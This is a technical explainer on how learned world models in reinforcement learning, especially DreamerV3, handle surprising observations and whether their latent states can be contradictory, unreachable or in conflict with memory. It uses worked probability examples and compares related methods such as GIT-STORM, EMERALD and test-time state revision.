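# How learned world models respond to surprising observations, and whether they can represent inconsistent states

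## World models, surprise and three kinds of inconsistent state

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next from its past observations and actions. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards, uses these networks in place of the real environment, which may be slow, expensive or dangerous to practise in. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a world model as a surrogate for the environment, in which an agent can try out actions before taking them.

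Every such network learns from limited experience, so an observation will eventually contradict its prediction. The network's internal summary of the situation then changes immediately, and its weights change later if it is still being trained. Because that summary is only a list of numbers, we can also ask whether it could describe a situation that contradicts itself or one that could never have come about. Explaining surprise and inconsistent states requires some terms from probability.

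### The agent and what it cannot see

In the standard setting, an agent and an environment take turns. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, picks an action, and gets a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. Its rule for picking actions is called its policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) gives the environment a hidden state that changes with each action and with some random noise. The observation depends on that state, with noise of its own, and usually reveals only part of it, which is called partial observability. For example, a robot in a corridor can't see the kitchen. Different places can also look alike, so one picture of a door may fit many spots in a building, each of which calls for a different action.

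The latest image is therefore not enough to act on, so the agent has to keep a summary of the past. The ideal summary is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done. To update it, the agent first uses its old belief and latest action to predict a distribution over the next state, called the prior. When the observation arrives, the agent uses it to correct the prior. The result is the posterior, which is the starting point for the next prediction.

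Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable" in general. World models approximate it by compressing the past into a vector of numbers, the latent state, and learning both the prediction and the correction from data.

### What a world model contains and what it is for

A full world model has four parts. An encoder turns an observation into a latent state. A dynamics network computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. A decoder turns a latent state back into a predicted observation, and a reward head predicts the reward. Many designs leave out one or more of these parts. When the dynamics network repeatedly takes its own output as its next input, it produces a rollout, which is a sequence of states predicted without new observations.

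The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes two uses of rollouts. The first is planning, in which the agent simulates several candidate action sequences before acting and picks the most promising. It commonly carries out only the first action, then plans again from the new observation. *LeWorldModel* (2026) works similarly. It encodes the current image and an image of the goal, then searches for actions whose predicted outcome lands near the goal in latent space. The second use is training a policy on rollouts, so that most of the agent's practice is simulated and it needs no search when it acts. A wrong prediction can make a planner choose a bad action immediately, though it may recover at the next observation, whereas a policy trained on wrong rollouts has the error in its weights.

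Designs fall into four broad families.

- Recurrent latent models, such as the Dreamer series up to DreamerV3, join a deterministic memory to a random latent variable and predict forward in that compact space (the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM).
- Image-generating models, such as DIAMOND, predict the pixels of the next frame with a diffusion network, which turns noise into a picture over several steps.
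- Feature-predicting models, such as DINO-WM and the JEPA family, predict an encoder's description of the next image and can do without a decoder.
- Value-only models, such as the game-playing system MuZero, predict rewards, future value and good actions, and never try to reconstruct what the agent will see.

The families do not correspond neatly to the two uses. *Self-Supervised Latent Action-Conditioned World Modeling for Time Series* (2026) lists Dreamer 4 and DIAMOND as models that train policies in imagination, and V-JEPA 2-AC as one that plans in latent space, steering a robot arm towards a goal image. Dreamer 4 also no longer uses the recurrent design. Murphy describes its world model as a video diffusion network that works on compressed frames.

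### One surprising report, worked exactly

Suppose a robot believes with probability 0.9 that a door is open. Its camera, which is right 80% of the time whether the door is open or closed, reports that the door is closed.

There are two ways to get that report. Either the door is open and the camera has erred, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or the door is closed and the camera is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The report as a whole had probability 0.26. Bayes' rule divides each of the two numbers by this total so that they add up to one again:

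$$P(\text{open} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

So the belief falls from 0.9 to 0.69. The robot should still think the door is probably open, because its earlier confidence outweighs one reading from a camera that errs one time in five.

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 definitions of surprise from neuroscience and machine learning, two of which matter most for world models. The first is surprisal, which depends only on the observation's probability and equals the negative logarithm of that probability. The report's surprisal is −ln 0.26 ≈ 1.35 nats, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms.

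The second is Bayesian surprise, which measures how far the report moved the belief. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution $q$ is from another, $p$:

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when $q$ puts weight where $p$ had little. With the posterior as $q$ and the prior as $p$, the open door contributes −0.182 and the closed door 0.346, so the Bayesian surprise is about 0.16 nats. *Novelty or Surprise?* describes a version that uses base-two logarithms and has a unit called the "wow". In that unit, the surprise from the door report is about a quarter of a wow.

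The order of the two distributions matters because the KL divergence is not symmetric. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the prior first, which would give 0.12 nats for the same report. Putting the posterior first matches the term in Dreamer's training loss. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* shows that, with this order, surprisal is the sum of Bayesian surprise and a remainder, which measures how odd the observation still looks after the update. For the door, 1.347 = 0.164 + 1.183. Most of the surprisal stays unexplained because the robot's updated belief is still that the door is probably open, in which case the report was an error.

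Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can even move in opposite directions. If the camera reports "closed" a second time, with an independent chance of error, that report is less improbable than the first, and its surprisal drops to 0.96 nats. But the probability that the door is open falls further than before, from 0.69 to 0.36, and the Bayesian surprise rises to 0.23 nats.

Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, count an observation as surprising only if it substantially changes the observer's beliefs, however rare it is. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* explains this with their "snow-screen paradox", an extreme case involving television static. The first burst of static surprises the viewer. Once the viewer has concluded that there is no signal, each further frame still has enormous surprisal, because its exact pattern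 of dots has almost certainly never appeared before, but it changes none of the viewer's beliefs.

It is less clear how often this matters in trained networks. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) measured surprise both ways in a network that watched ordinary physical events and versions that violated physics, and found only slight differences between the two measures. This suggests that the choice of measure matters little when comparing such matched videos, but it provides little evidence about inputs like static, where the two measures should differ.

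### A report that no state allows

Suppose the camera sends back a picture of a solid brick wall where the doorway should be, and the robot's model gives this picture probability zero whether the door is open or closed. The picture's total probability is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0, so its surprisal is infinite. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, which leaves the updated belief undefined. The rule supports neither keeping the old belief nor switching to even odds.

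The usual remedy is never to assign a probability of zero. Suppose the camera has a 1% chance of malfunctioning and producing this particular picture, whether the door is open or closed. Then the picture has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, and the belief about the door stays at 0.9 because the picture is equally likely in both cases. This seems like the right response, because the robot has seen something very strange but learned nothing about the door. However, it requires someone to have included malfunctions in the model beforehand.

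A learned encoder behaves differently from either version. Murphy describes how designers train the encoder to approximate the posterior, because computing it exactly would require summing over every possible latent state. The trained encoder passes the image through its layers and outputs the parameters of a distribution, without performing the division in Bayes' rule. Any image of the right size, including the brick wall, produces a distribution.

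So the network doesn't divide by zero or report an error, but its answer may not make sense. The encoder was trained only on the observations in its data, so for an image out of distribution (unlike anything in that data), its output isn't guaranteed to be close to what a careful Bayesian would conclude. It could be a confident "open". The KL divergence between the network's prior and its posterior will still normally be finite, but it measures only how far the network's own output moved. It can be small even for an impossible image if the encoder maps that image onto something the model expected.

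### Noise, ignorance and change

The uncertainty in a prediction can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as the fall of a fair coin, and remains however much data the model gets. The camera's error rate behaves the same way as long as the camera doesn't change. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data could fill. For example, a robot that has never pressed a certain switch can't reliably predict what the switch does, but a few presses would be enough to learn it.

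A single predicted probability doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from a lack of knowledge. A network may give 50% to heads after ten thousand tosses of a coin, and also 50% to a light coming on when the switch is one it has never met. Separately trained networks will tend to agree about the coin but may well disagree about the switch, so researchers use the spread among their predictions, called ensemble disagreement, to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Murphy distinguishes both kinds of uncertainty from uncertainty about the present state. For example, a robot can have an exact model of how doors and cameras work and still be uncertain whether a particular door is open.

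A single unexpected observation is similarly ambiguous. It may be a one-off, such as a camera glitch, or the first sign of a novelty, a lasting change in how the environment looks or works, and the two may look the same at first. If the camera glitches once, the robot should adjust its belief a little and leave its model of doors unchanged. If somebody has replaced the hinged door with a sliding one, every prediction about pushing it will be wrong from now on, and the model needs revising.

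Modirshanechi and colleagues show how an exact Bayesian would handle this. Their model allows that at any step, with some small probability, the hidden facts change abruptly and then stay changed. The updated belief is a mixture:

$$\text{new belief} = (1-\gamma)\,\text{(old belief, updated)} + \gamma\,\text{(starting belief, updated)}$$

The weight $\gamma$ is the probability, given the observation, that a change has just happened. It rises when the observation fits the starting belief better than the current one, so an observation can be improbable without raising $\gamma$.

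In the door example, suppose the robot gave the door even odds of being open before its belief rose to 0.9, and that at each step there is a 1% chance that someone has been through the house and left each door open or closed at random. The camera's "closed" report raises the probability of such a change from 1% to about 1.9%, and the belief that the door is open falls to 0.68, about what it would be if such changes were impossible. In a busy house where the chance is 20%, the same report raises it to 32% and the belief falls to 0.53. So how much one odd observation should count depends on how often the agent expects its world to change. Most learned world models have no explicit variable for this, and researchers attach separate novelty detectors to them instead.

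### Contradictory, unreachable and conflicting states

A latent state has meaning only as interpreted by the decoder, the policy, or a small network that researchers train to extract facts from the vector. That interpretation can be inconsistent.

In a contradictory state, the parts describe facts that cannot all be true at once. For example, a household has one cat, and the latent state represents it as both asleep on the bed and out in the garden.

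An unreachable state is coherent in itself, but the environment's rules do not allow it to follow from the current one. For example, a mug is on the kitchen table, and the model predicts that one step later, with nobody in the room, it will be inside a locked cupboard. In a small hand-written model, an engineer can rule out such transitions, as in Murphy's three-state example, where most transitions have probability zero. A neural network that learned its transitions from data has no list of forbidden ones.

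The third kind is a memory-evidence conflict, in which memory contradicts the current observation. For example, the robot shut the fridge a minute ago, but the camera now shows it wide open. There may be a good explanation, such as a failed latch or a faulty camera, and the practical problem is how much weight to give the memory and the observation.

All of these differ from being unsure which of two consistent states holds, which ordinary probability can express. After the camera's first report, the robot assigns a probability of 0.69 to "open" and 0.31 to "closed". Each state is consistent by itself, the two probabilities add up to one, and "open and closed at once" has a probability of zero.

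However, a learned model can turn reasonable uncertainty into contradictory states. Suppose a model of a working lamp correctly gives even odds to "switch on, lamp lit" and "switch off, lamp dark". If the network stores switch and lamp as separate variables and samples each independently, half of its samples will show a lit lamp with the switch off or a dark lamp with the switch on. Averaging can cause a similar problem. Murphy describes feature-predicting models that learn to match the mean of the next latent state. If the mug is equally likely to end up at the left or right end of a shelf, and the features encode its position in a simple way, the mean puts it in the middle, where it never stands. Someone who finds that vector inside a network needs to know whether it describes one situation or a spread of several before calling it inconsistent.

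## DreamerV3 when one frame contradicts its memory

DreamerV3 is the third version of an agent that trains its policy inside a learned world model. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran it with one fixed configuration on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. To their knowledge, it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations or a hand-made series of easier tasks.

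DreamerV3 computes one part of its latent state before each frame arrives and the other part afterwards, so the two parts can be inconsistent when a frame contradicts earlier ones.

### The recurrent state-space model

At each time step $t$, the world model uses these equations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
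\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{image:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{reward:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{continuation:}\quad & \hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The vector $h_t$ is the memory. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network with adjustable gates that control what it keeps, computes $h_t$ from the previous memory, the previous random latent $z_{t-1}$ and the previous action $a_{t-1}$. It does not use the current frame $x_t$. The prior predicts the current random latent $z_t$ from the memory alone, while the posterior, which the encoder outputs, depends on both the memory and the frame. Three other networks, called heads, predict the image, the reward and whether the episode will continue.

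The random latent is a list of categorical variables, a design that *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) introduced with DreamerV2. Each variable, or component, takes one of a set of codes, and sampling $z_t$ means drawing one code for each component from learned probabilities. The number of memory units is eight times the model dimension, and the number of codes per component is one sixteenth of it, so a model dimension of 1,024 gives 8,192 memory units and 64 codes per component. The codes acquire meanings only through training.

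Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into both the prior and the posterior. With 64 codes, every code has a probability of at least 1 in 6,400. The prior therefore never rules out a code that the encoder outputs, and the KL divergence of one component can't exceed about 8.7 nats. This resembles the remedy for the brick-wall picture, where a small chance of malfunction kept the surprisal finite. But Hafner and colleagues added the 1% because they had seen spikes in the KL divergence during training, and it doesn't represent a broken camera or any other explanation of the odd frame.

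### One surprising frame, step by step

Suppose an agent in a simulated house sees a key in a drawer, closes the drawer and leaves to look for the matching lock. When it returns and opens the drawer, the drawer is empty. DreamerV3 processes this frame as follows.

1. The GRU combines the previous memory, the previous latent and the action "open the drawer" into $h_t$. If the memory has kept the key until now, $h_t$ still encodes it, because the network has not yet received any information about the empty drawer.
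2. The encoder takes $h_t$ and the new frame and outputs a probability for every code of every component. The agent samples $z_t$ from these probabilities.
3. The actor, which is the network that serves as the policy, takes $h_t$ and $z_t$ and outputs a distribution over actions. The agent samples one and carries it out.
4. At the next time step, the GRU combines $h_t$, $z_t$ and that action into $h_{t+1}$, and the empty drawer can affect the memory for the first time.

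None of these steps uses the prior. DreamerV3 needs the prior for training and imagined rollouts, but in the real environment it samples actions from the actor without looking ahead. A frame that would have been very unlikely under the prior goes through the same steps as an expected one, and no step measures how unlikely it was.

Researchers who want such a measurement have to add it. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, compute the KL divergence from prior to posterior while the agent is running and use it to decide which sensors to trust. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) describes a slower check. The world model predicts 16 steps ahead and decodes the predictions into images, and once the 16 real frames have arrived, the detector averages the differences between the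 predicted and real frames. In an unmodified DreamerV3, surprise affects behaviour only through $h_t$ and $z_t$.

It can go on affecting behaviour for some time, because the odd latent enters the next memory. How much of the old memory survives depends on the GRU's gates. For a single memory unit, the standard update is

$$h_{t+1} = (1-u)\,h_t + u\,c$$

where $c$ is a newly computed candidate value and $u$, the gate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that one unit has the value 1 when the key is in the drawer, and that every frame of the empty drawer produces a candidate of 0. With a gate of 0.3, the unit falls to 0.7 after one such frame and to 0.34 after three. With a gate of 0.95, one frame nearly erases the key.

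The gate does a similar job to $\gamma$, the weight that an exact Bayesian gives to the possibility that the world has just changed. But $\gamma$ follows from an explicit probability of change, whereas the network computes its gates using trained weights. Training may make the gates open widely after a real change and only a little after a glitch, if distinguishing the two was useful on the training data.

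A bad encoding can also do lasting damage by the same route. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them under seven unseen kinds of visual distraction, including changes to background and lighting. DreamerV3 averaged 635 points on six simulated control tasks. VIGOR, which trains another world model, TD-MPC2, to make the same predictions from plain and distorted images, averaged 778, compared with 599 for TD-MPC2 alone. Park and colleagues argue that distracting images first produce abnormal latents, and that the error then compounds as the model predicts further steps from them. DreamerV3 doesn't predict ahead when it acts, so the error would have to accumulate through its memory. We can't tell from the scores how much of the harm comes from that and how much from the bad encoding of the current frame.

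### What the agent does about the missing key

DreamerV3's state can hold a conflict between memory and evidence, and one arises easily because the network computes $h_t$ without the current frame. When the drawer opens, $z_t$ is therefore the first part of the state that can reflect the key's absence. The actor then receives both $h_t$ and $z_t$. The conflict can last beyond that step if the gates preserve part of the old memory.

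All this assumes that DreamerV3's memory still contains the key. If it doesn't, an empty drawer creates no conflict to resolve. In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) tested memory in random mazes where an agent has to keep returning to coloured targets. In the two-dimensional version, the agent sees only the three-by-three patch around it. A variant of DreamerV3 that carries its memory over between training sequences scored 121 in the smallest maze, close to a human player's 126. In the largest, it scored 46, against the human's 201. The paper also shows DreamerV3 returning to its starting position in a three-dimensional maze and then predicting an incoherent future. The scores reflect navigation and training as well as memory, but they suggest that DreamerV3 can lose facts it needs when it has a lot to remember.

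$z_t$ also doesn't have to be a plain record of the frame, because the encoder receives the memory $h_t$ too. If the drawer is dark or only half open, the remembered key can shift the posterior towards "key inside". That may be reasonable, as it was for the robot with the unreliable camera. Every head also receives $h_t$, so $z_t$ doesn't need to repeat what the memory contains. One code could mean "as remembered" and another "not as remembered", and the image head could still reconstruct the frame.

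The encoder may also miss the key altogether. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) compared real frames from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, with the images that DreamerV3 reconstructed from its state. In the five frames with the largest errors, out of 1,024 test frames, the reconstructions lacked diamonds and the arrows that skeletons shoot. These are worst cases, and the state might still have contained the missing objects if the decoder failed to reconstruct them.

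An earlier experiment also suggests that DreamerV3 can encode the wrong details. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) replaced the backgrounds of control tasks with unrelated real-world videos and found that DreamerV3 concentrated on background details at the expense of those that mattered for the task. The encoder could easily miss a small key in the same way. If it outputs the same codes for a drawer with a key and one without, the state continues to represent a key that isn't there, without any conflict, and the agent reaches for it.

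If both sides of the conflict reach the actor, the architecture has no rule for whether current evidence or memory takes priority. The actor is a three-layer network that takes $h_t$ and $z_t$ as one input, and its weights determine how it responds to them. Suppose it is trained in a house where another character sometimes steals keys. The agent then regularly encounters states that combine a remembered key with an empty drawer, and it gets more reward by searching elsewhere, so the policy learns to follow $z_t$. If instead nobody steals anything but the camera sometimes fails to show small objects, the agent does better by reaching into the drawer anyway, and the policy learns to follow the memory. If neither happened in training, the combination is out of distribution for the actor, and its response is an extrapolation.

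DreamerV3's training method makes such combinations rarer still. The actor learns from imagined trajectories of 16 states, and only the first state of each comes from a real frame in the replay buffer. For the rest, the model samples $z$ from the prior, which depends only on the memory. If the prior has learned that keys stay where the agent left them, the imagined drawers will nearly always contain their keys, so the actor trains on missing keys almost entirely through the real cases in the buffer. This follows from the design. A direct test would combine the memory from an episode with a key and the latent from a matching episode without one, then check which action the actor selects.

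### Independent components and mixed-up facts

DreamerV3's prior can also produce a contradictory state, because of the way it samples. Given the memory, it draws each component of the latent independently:

$$p(z_t \mid h_t) = \prod_i p(z_t^{(i)} \mid h_t)$$

Hafner and colleagues chose this factorised form because it makes sampling fast, which matters when the agent imagines a great many steps.

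Suppose two futures are equally likely, "door open, light on" and "door closed, light off". One component codes the door and another codes the light. The prior can do no better than give each component even odds, so half of its samples mix the two futures, for example by pairing an open door with a light that is off. More linked facts make this worse, and with four, each in its own component, only one sample in eight is coherent.

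The labels here are illustrative. Nothing in DreamerV3 requires the door and the light to have separate components, and its training discourages it. One term of the loss, the representation loss, penalises the encoder for latents that the prior fails to predict. Suppose a frame shows the open door and the light. If the two facts are in separate components, the prior gave each component's code a probability of one half, so the KL divergence is $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$ nats, ignoring the 1% mixture. If a single component codes the whole scene, with one code for each future, the divergence is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and every sample is coherent. Hafner and colleagues say that this pressure towards predictable latents allows them to use a factorised prior.

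The representation loss doesn't guarantee that every sample will be coherent, because it has a small weight and stops acting once the divergence, summed over all components, drops below 1 nat. A component with 64 codes can also distinguish only 64 situations, so a complicated room has to be spread over several components, and some facts in different components may still be linked. The equations show that DreamerV3 can sample real contradictions, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

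These mixtures should be more common in imagination than in the real environment. The encoder also samples its components independently, but a clear frame makes one value of each component nearly certain, and these values agree because they all depend on the same frame. A blurred or dark frame may leave several linked components uncertain, and the encoder can then sample values that contradict each other, as the prior can. Whether the sampled latent comes from the prior or the encoder, it goes into the GRU, which computes the next memory as if an open door and a dark room had occurred together.

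A sample that mixes features of incompatible states does not represent uncertainty between them. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) points out that Dreamer learns a full distribution over latents but samples a single state for each imagined trajectory, so each trajectory follows one outcome and the alternatives appear only in other trajectories. The paper proposes a particle filter, which carries several sampled states forward in parallel to keep competing hypotheses about the future separate. It uses the filter with continuous latents, where averaging incompatible futures is a particular danger, and notes that DreamerV3 adopted categorical codes partly to represent several distinct outcomes. These codes allow one component to encode "open" or "closed" rather than a half-open door, but they don't ensure that other components are consistent with it.

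### Priors that sample the components together

A more direct solution is a joint prior, in which the choice for one component can depend on the choices for the others. *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (Meo, Lică and colleagues, 2024) introduces one for STORM, a world model similar to Dreamer's that uses a transformer as its memory. STORM's original prior is a small network that takes only $h$ as input. The replacement, in a model called GIT-STORM, also takes the parts of the latent that it has already sampled.

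During training, a random selection of the components is hidden, and the network learns to predict them from the memory and the visible components. Sampling has a draft phase, in which the network fills in the components one group at a time, and a revision phase, in which it resamples each group given all the others. In the door example, it might first draw "open". Its prediction for the light then takes that choice as an input, and if it has learned how the two facts go together, it gives "on" nearly all the probability.

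Meo and colleagues wanted to avoid predicting states that cannot occur in the environment, which is close to the problem here. Their results are positive overall but mixed. On Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which agents get little experience, GIT-STORM's mean score was 112.6% of human level, against 104% for DreamerV3. Its median was lower, at 42.6% against 49%.

One measure of the new prior's effect on prediction is the Fréchet Video Distance, which is lower when generated videos are more like real ones. In a separate video model called TECO, replacing the simple prior with the masked one reduced this distance from 153 to 48 on videos from a simulated three-dimensional environment, and from 228 to 199 on a dataset of real videos. GIT-STORM also had a lower distance than STORM in two of the three Atari games reported, including Freeway (80 versus 105), but a higher one in Boxing (1,580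 versus 1,458).

A video distance is only indirect evidence about contradictions, because it measures the overall resemblance between sets of videos. A light that is on when it should be off may hardly change it. The method can also introduce errors. Meo and colleagues used only one round of revision to save time, and they report that the sampling can filter out small objects, like the ball, in games such as Pong and Breakout. For training, a coherent picture of Pong without the ball is arguably worse than a slightly inconsistent one that includes it.

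Burchi and Timofte's EMERALD, which they compared with DreamerV3 on Crafter, has a similar prior over a four-by-four grid of latents. It samples everything in parallel, keeps the choices it gave the highest probability, and resamples the others over a few rounds. If the first round produces "open" and "off", the network may keep "open" and correct the light in the next round. Components resampled in the same round are still chosen without using each other's new values, so some mixing remains possible.

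EMERALD scored 58.1% on Crafter and was the first method to surpass human experts there within ten million steps. Its grid and transformer memory also differ from DreamerV3's design, so the score doesn't show how much the joint prior contributed. Unlike DreamerV3's encoder, EMERALD's receives only the frame. In the drawer example, a remembered key therefore can't influence the latent, and any correction from memory has to happen in the networks that receive both the latent and the memory.

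### Revising the state before acting

A joint prior improves what the model imagines but doesn't change how it responds to a real frame. The encoder still infers the state in one pass, and the agent acts on it. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a trained DreamerV3 extra computation to revise its inferred state at each step, without changing its weights.

The method starts with DreamerV3's usual memory $h_t$ and latent $z_t$, but uses the most probable codes for the latent instead of sampling them. The model predicts a few short futures from this state, and the method scores how coherent they are. It then takes a gradient step on $h_t$ to change the memory slightly and improve the score. The encoder recomputes $z_t$ from the new memory and the same frame. After several rounds, the actor chooses an action from the revised state.

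The main score, which they call state information gain, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{j} D_{KL}\big(q(z_{t+j} \mid h_{t+j}, \hat x_{t+j}) \,\|\, p(\hat z_{t+j} \mid h_{t+j})\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of imagined steps. No real future frames exist yet, so the decoder draws the image $\hat x$ that the model expects, and the encoder reads that image back. The score is low when the result agrees with the prior, which is to say when the model's own imagined images wouldn't surprise it. A second version of the score uses ensemble disagreement. In both versions, a penalty applies if the revised latent distribution moves more than 1 nat from the original one, so that the state still fits the current frame.

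Benfeghoul and colleagues tested this in two 3D navigation tasks, the Atari game Alien and a small navigation task of their own. Using the main score made reconstructions of what the agent saw more accurate in both 3D tasks and slightly more accurate in Alien. Imagining 8 or 16 steps worked best in the 3D tasks, where much of the environment is out of view. In Alien, where the agent sees the whole screen, one step was usually best and imagining more often made the results worse.

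The effect on task scores is harder to interpret. In the paper's own task, an episode could be restarted from exactly the same layout with and without revision. The table gives average scores for all episodes and for those in which the unmodified agent scored below a threshold.

| Unmodified agent's score | Share of episodes | Unmodified | State information gain | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
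| Any | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Below 0.90 | 67% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Below 0.50 | 17% | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Below 0 | 4% | −0.20 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Revision did not raise the average score, but it helped a lot in the episodes where the unmodified agent had done badly. Benfeghoul and colleagues take this to mean that revision helps most when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. However, some of the pattern would appear even if revision did nothing useful. Choosing the unmodified agent's worst episodes selects for bad luck as well as difficulty, so almost any change to the agent's path might bring the score back towards the average of about 0.67. The revised scores in the last two rows are close to that average, and revision often lowered the score in the episodes where the unmodified agent had done best. Changing the memory by random amounts of the same size would have been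 a useful control. The improved reconstructions are better evidence than the scores that revision makes the state more accurate.

It isn't clear what this method would do about the missing key. It rewards a state for leading to a coherent imagined future, and "the key is in the drawer" may lead to one just as coherent as "someone has taken the key". The current frame affects the result only through the encoder and the penalty, because Benfeghoul and colleagues left out the term that would measure how well the state explains the image. They suggest adding it for the current frame, where the real image is available. They also propose revising only when the agent is uncertain, rather than at every step as their version does.

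The recent method most similar to this idea changes the weights and leaves the inferred state alone. In their maze experiments, Burchi and colleagues copy the trained agent at the start of each test episode and keep training the copy as it explores. Half of its training data comes from the current episode and half from the old replay buffer, which keeps it from overfitting to a few new frames. The encoder and decoder stay fixed, while the memory network, the prior and the policy adapt.

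In the largest two-dimensional maze, this raised DreamerV3's score from 46 to 185, and the KL divergence between its predictions and the latents the encoder then produced fell from 115 to 66. Two other world models also improved greatly in this maze, and both overtook the human player. In the smallest maze, where DreamerV3 already did well, its score hardly changed.

These gains are much bigger than any that came from revising the state, but the method helps the agent learn the layout of one maze over thousands of steps. Burchi and colleagues found that the benefit grew with the number of steps collected. A single frame of an empty drawer would be one item in a training set of mostly older data, and the agent has to choose its next action before that frame can have much effect on the weights.

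## How DreamerV3's training turns a rare event into a probability

When DreamerV3 opens a drawer and finds the key gone, its latent state changes at that step, but its expectations about drawers change only when training adjusts the weights. Training replays stored experience many times, in batches of 16 sequences of 64 steps each. An earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), lists about 32 training passes per collected step for Minecraft and 512 for simulated control tasks. What the model learns from a missing key depends on the loss, the number that training reduces.

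### The three loss terms

At each step of a replayed sequence, the world model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

With $q$ for the posterior and $p$ for the prior over the random latent, the terms are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
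\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1,\; D_{KL}(\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p)\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1,\; D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p))\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The prediction loss is low when the heads accurately predict the image, the reward and whether the episode continues from the latent state. For images, it amounts to the squared error between reconstructed and real pixels.

The dynamics loss and the representation loss both use the same value, the Bayesian surprise, but they train different networks. Training treats whatever is inside the stop-gradient operator, sg, as fixed. The dynamics loss therefore moves the prior towards the encoder's output for the frame, and the representation loss moves the encoder towards latents that the prior can predict. Because the representation loss has a tenth of the weight, a surprising frame mainly corrects the prediction and only slightly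 changes how the model encodes such frames. This arrangement is called KL balancing. The ratio was smaller in the first version of Hafner and colleagues' paper, which gave the dynamics loss a weight of 0.5. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) still uses that setting for its DreamerV3 baseline.

The "max" in both terms sets a floor of one nat. When the divergence at a step falls below this floor, the term stays at 1 and has no effect on the weights. Without a limit like this, the model could make its latents easy to predict by putting no information in them. Hafner and colleagues removed their robustness techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that KL balancing and the floor contributed most to performance.

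### A key that goes missing once in 1,000 visits

Say the agent has reopened the drawer 1,000 times with the key in its memory, and once the key was gone. Nothing in the memory indicated which visit that would be. To keep the arithmetic simple, let one component of the latent code the key, and let every frame be clear enough for the encoder to be practically certain. The KL divergence is then just the negative logarithm of the probability that the prior gave to the code that came up. If the prior gives "gone" a probability of $p$, the average divergence per visit is

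$$-0.001 \ln p - 0.999 \ln(1-p)$$

The average loss is lowest at $p = 0.001$, the frequency with which the key is missing. The loss is then $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$ nats when the key is missing and about 0.001 nats on each ordinary visit.

The training updates balance at the same point. Each visit where the key is missing raises the prior's score for "gone" in proportion to $1-p$, and each ordinary visit lowers it in proportion to $p$. When $p$ is 0.001, one increase of 0.999 cancels 999 decreases of 0.001.

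A loss of this kind has no value that stands for "impossible". Setting $p$ to zero would lower the loss by 0.001 nats on each ordinary visit but make it infinite on the exception. If the key had never gone missing, training would keep pushing $p$ towards zero without reaching it, whether the rules of the house forbade missing keys or nobody had stolen one yet. So if the model learns anything like the rule "keys stay where the agent left them", it learns it as a small probability that the key is missing, which one counterexample in the data is enough to raise. The data come from the replay buffer, which may include visits from before the house changed.

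The figure of 6.9 nats applies if a single component encodes the event. If the missing key also changes a second component, that adds another 6.9 nats. Because the prior samples components independently, it would draw both codes together only once in a million visits, but just one of them about once in 500. In nearly all the imagined thefts, then, only one of the two components would change.

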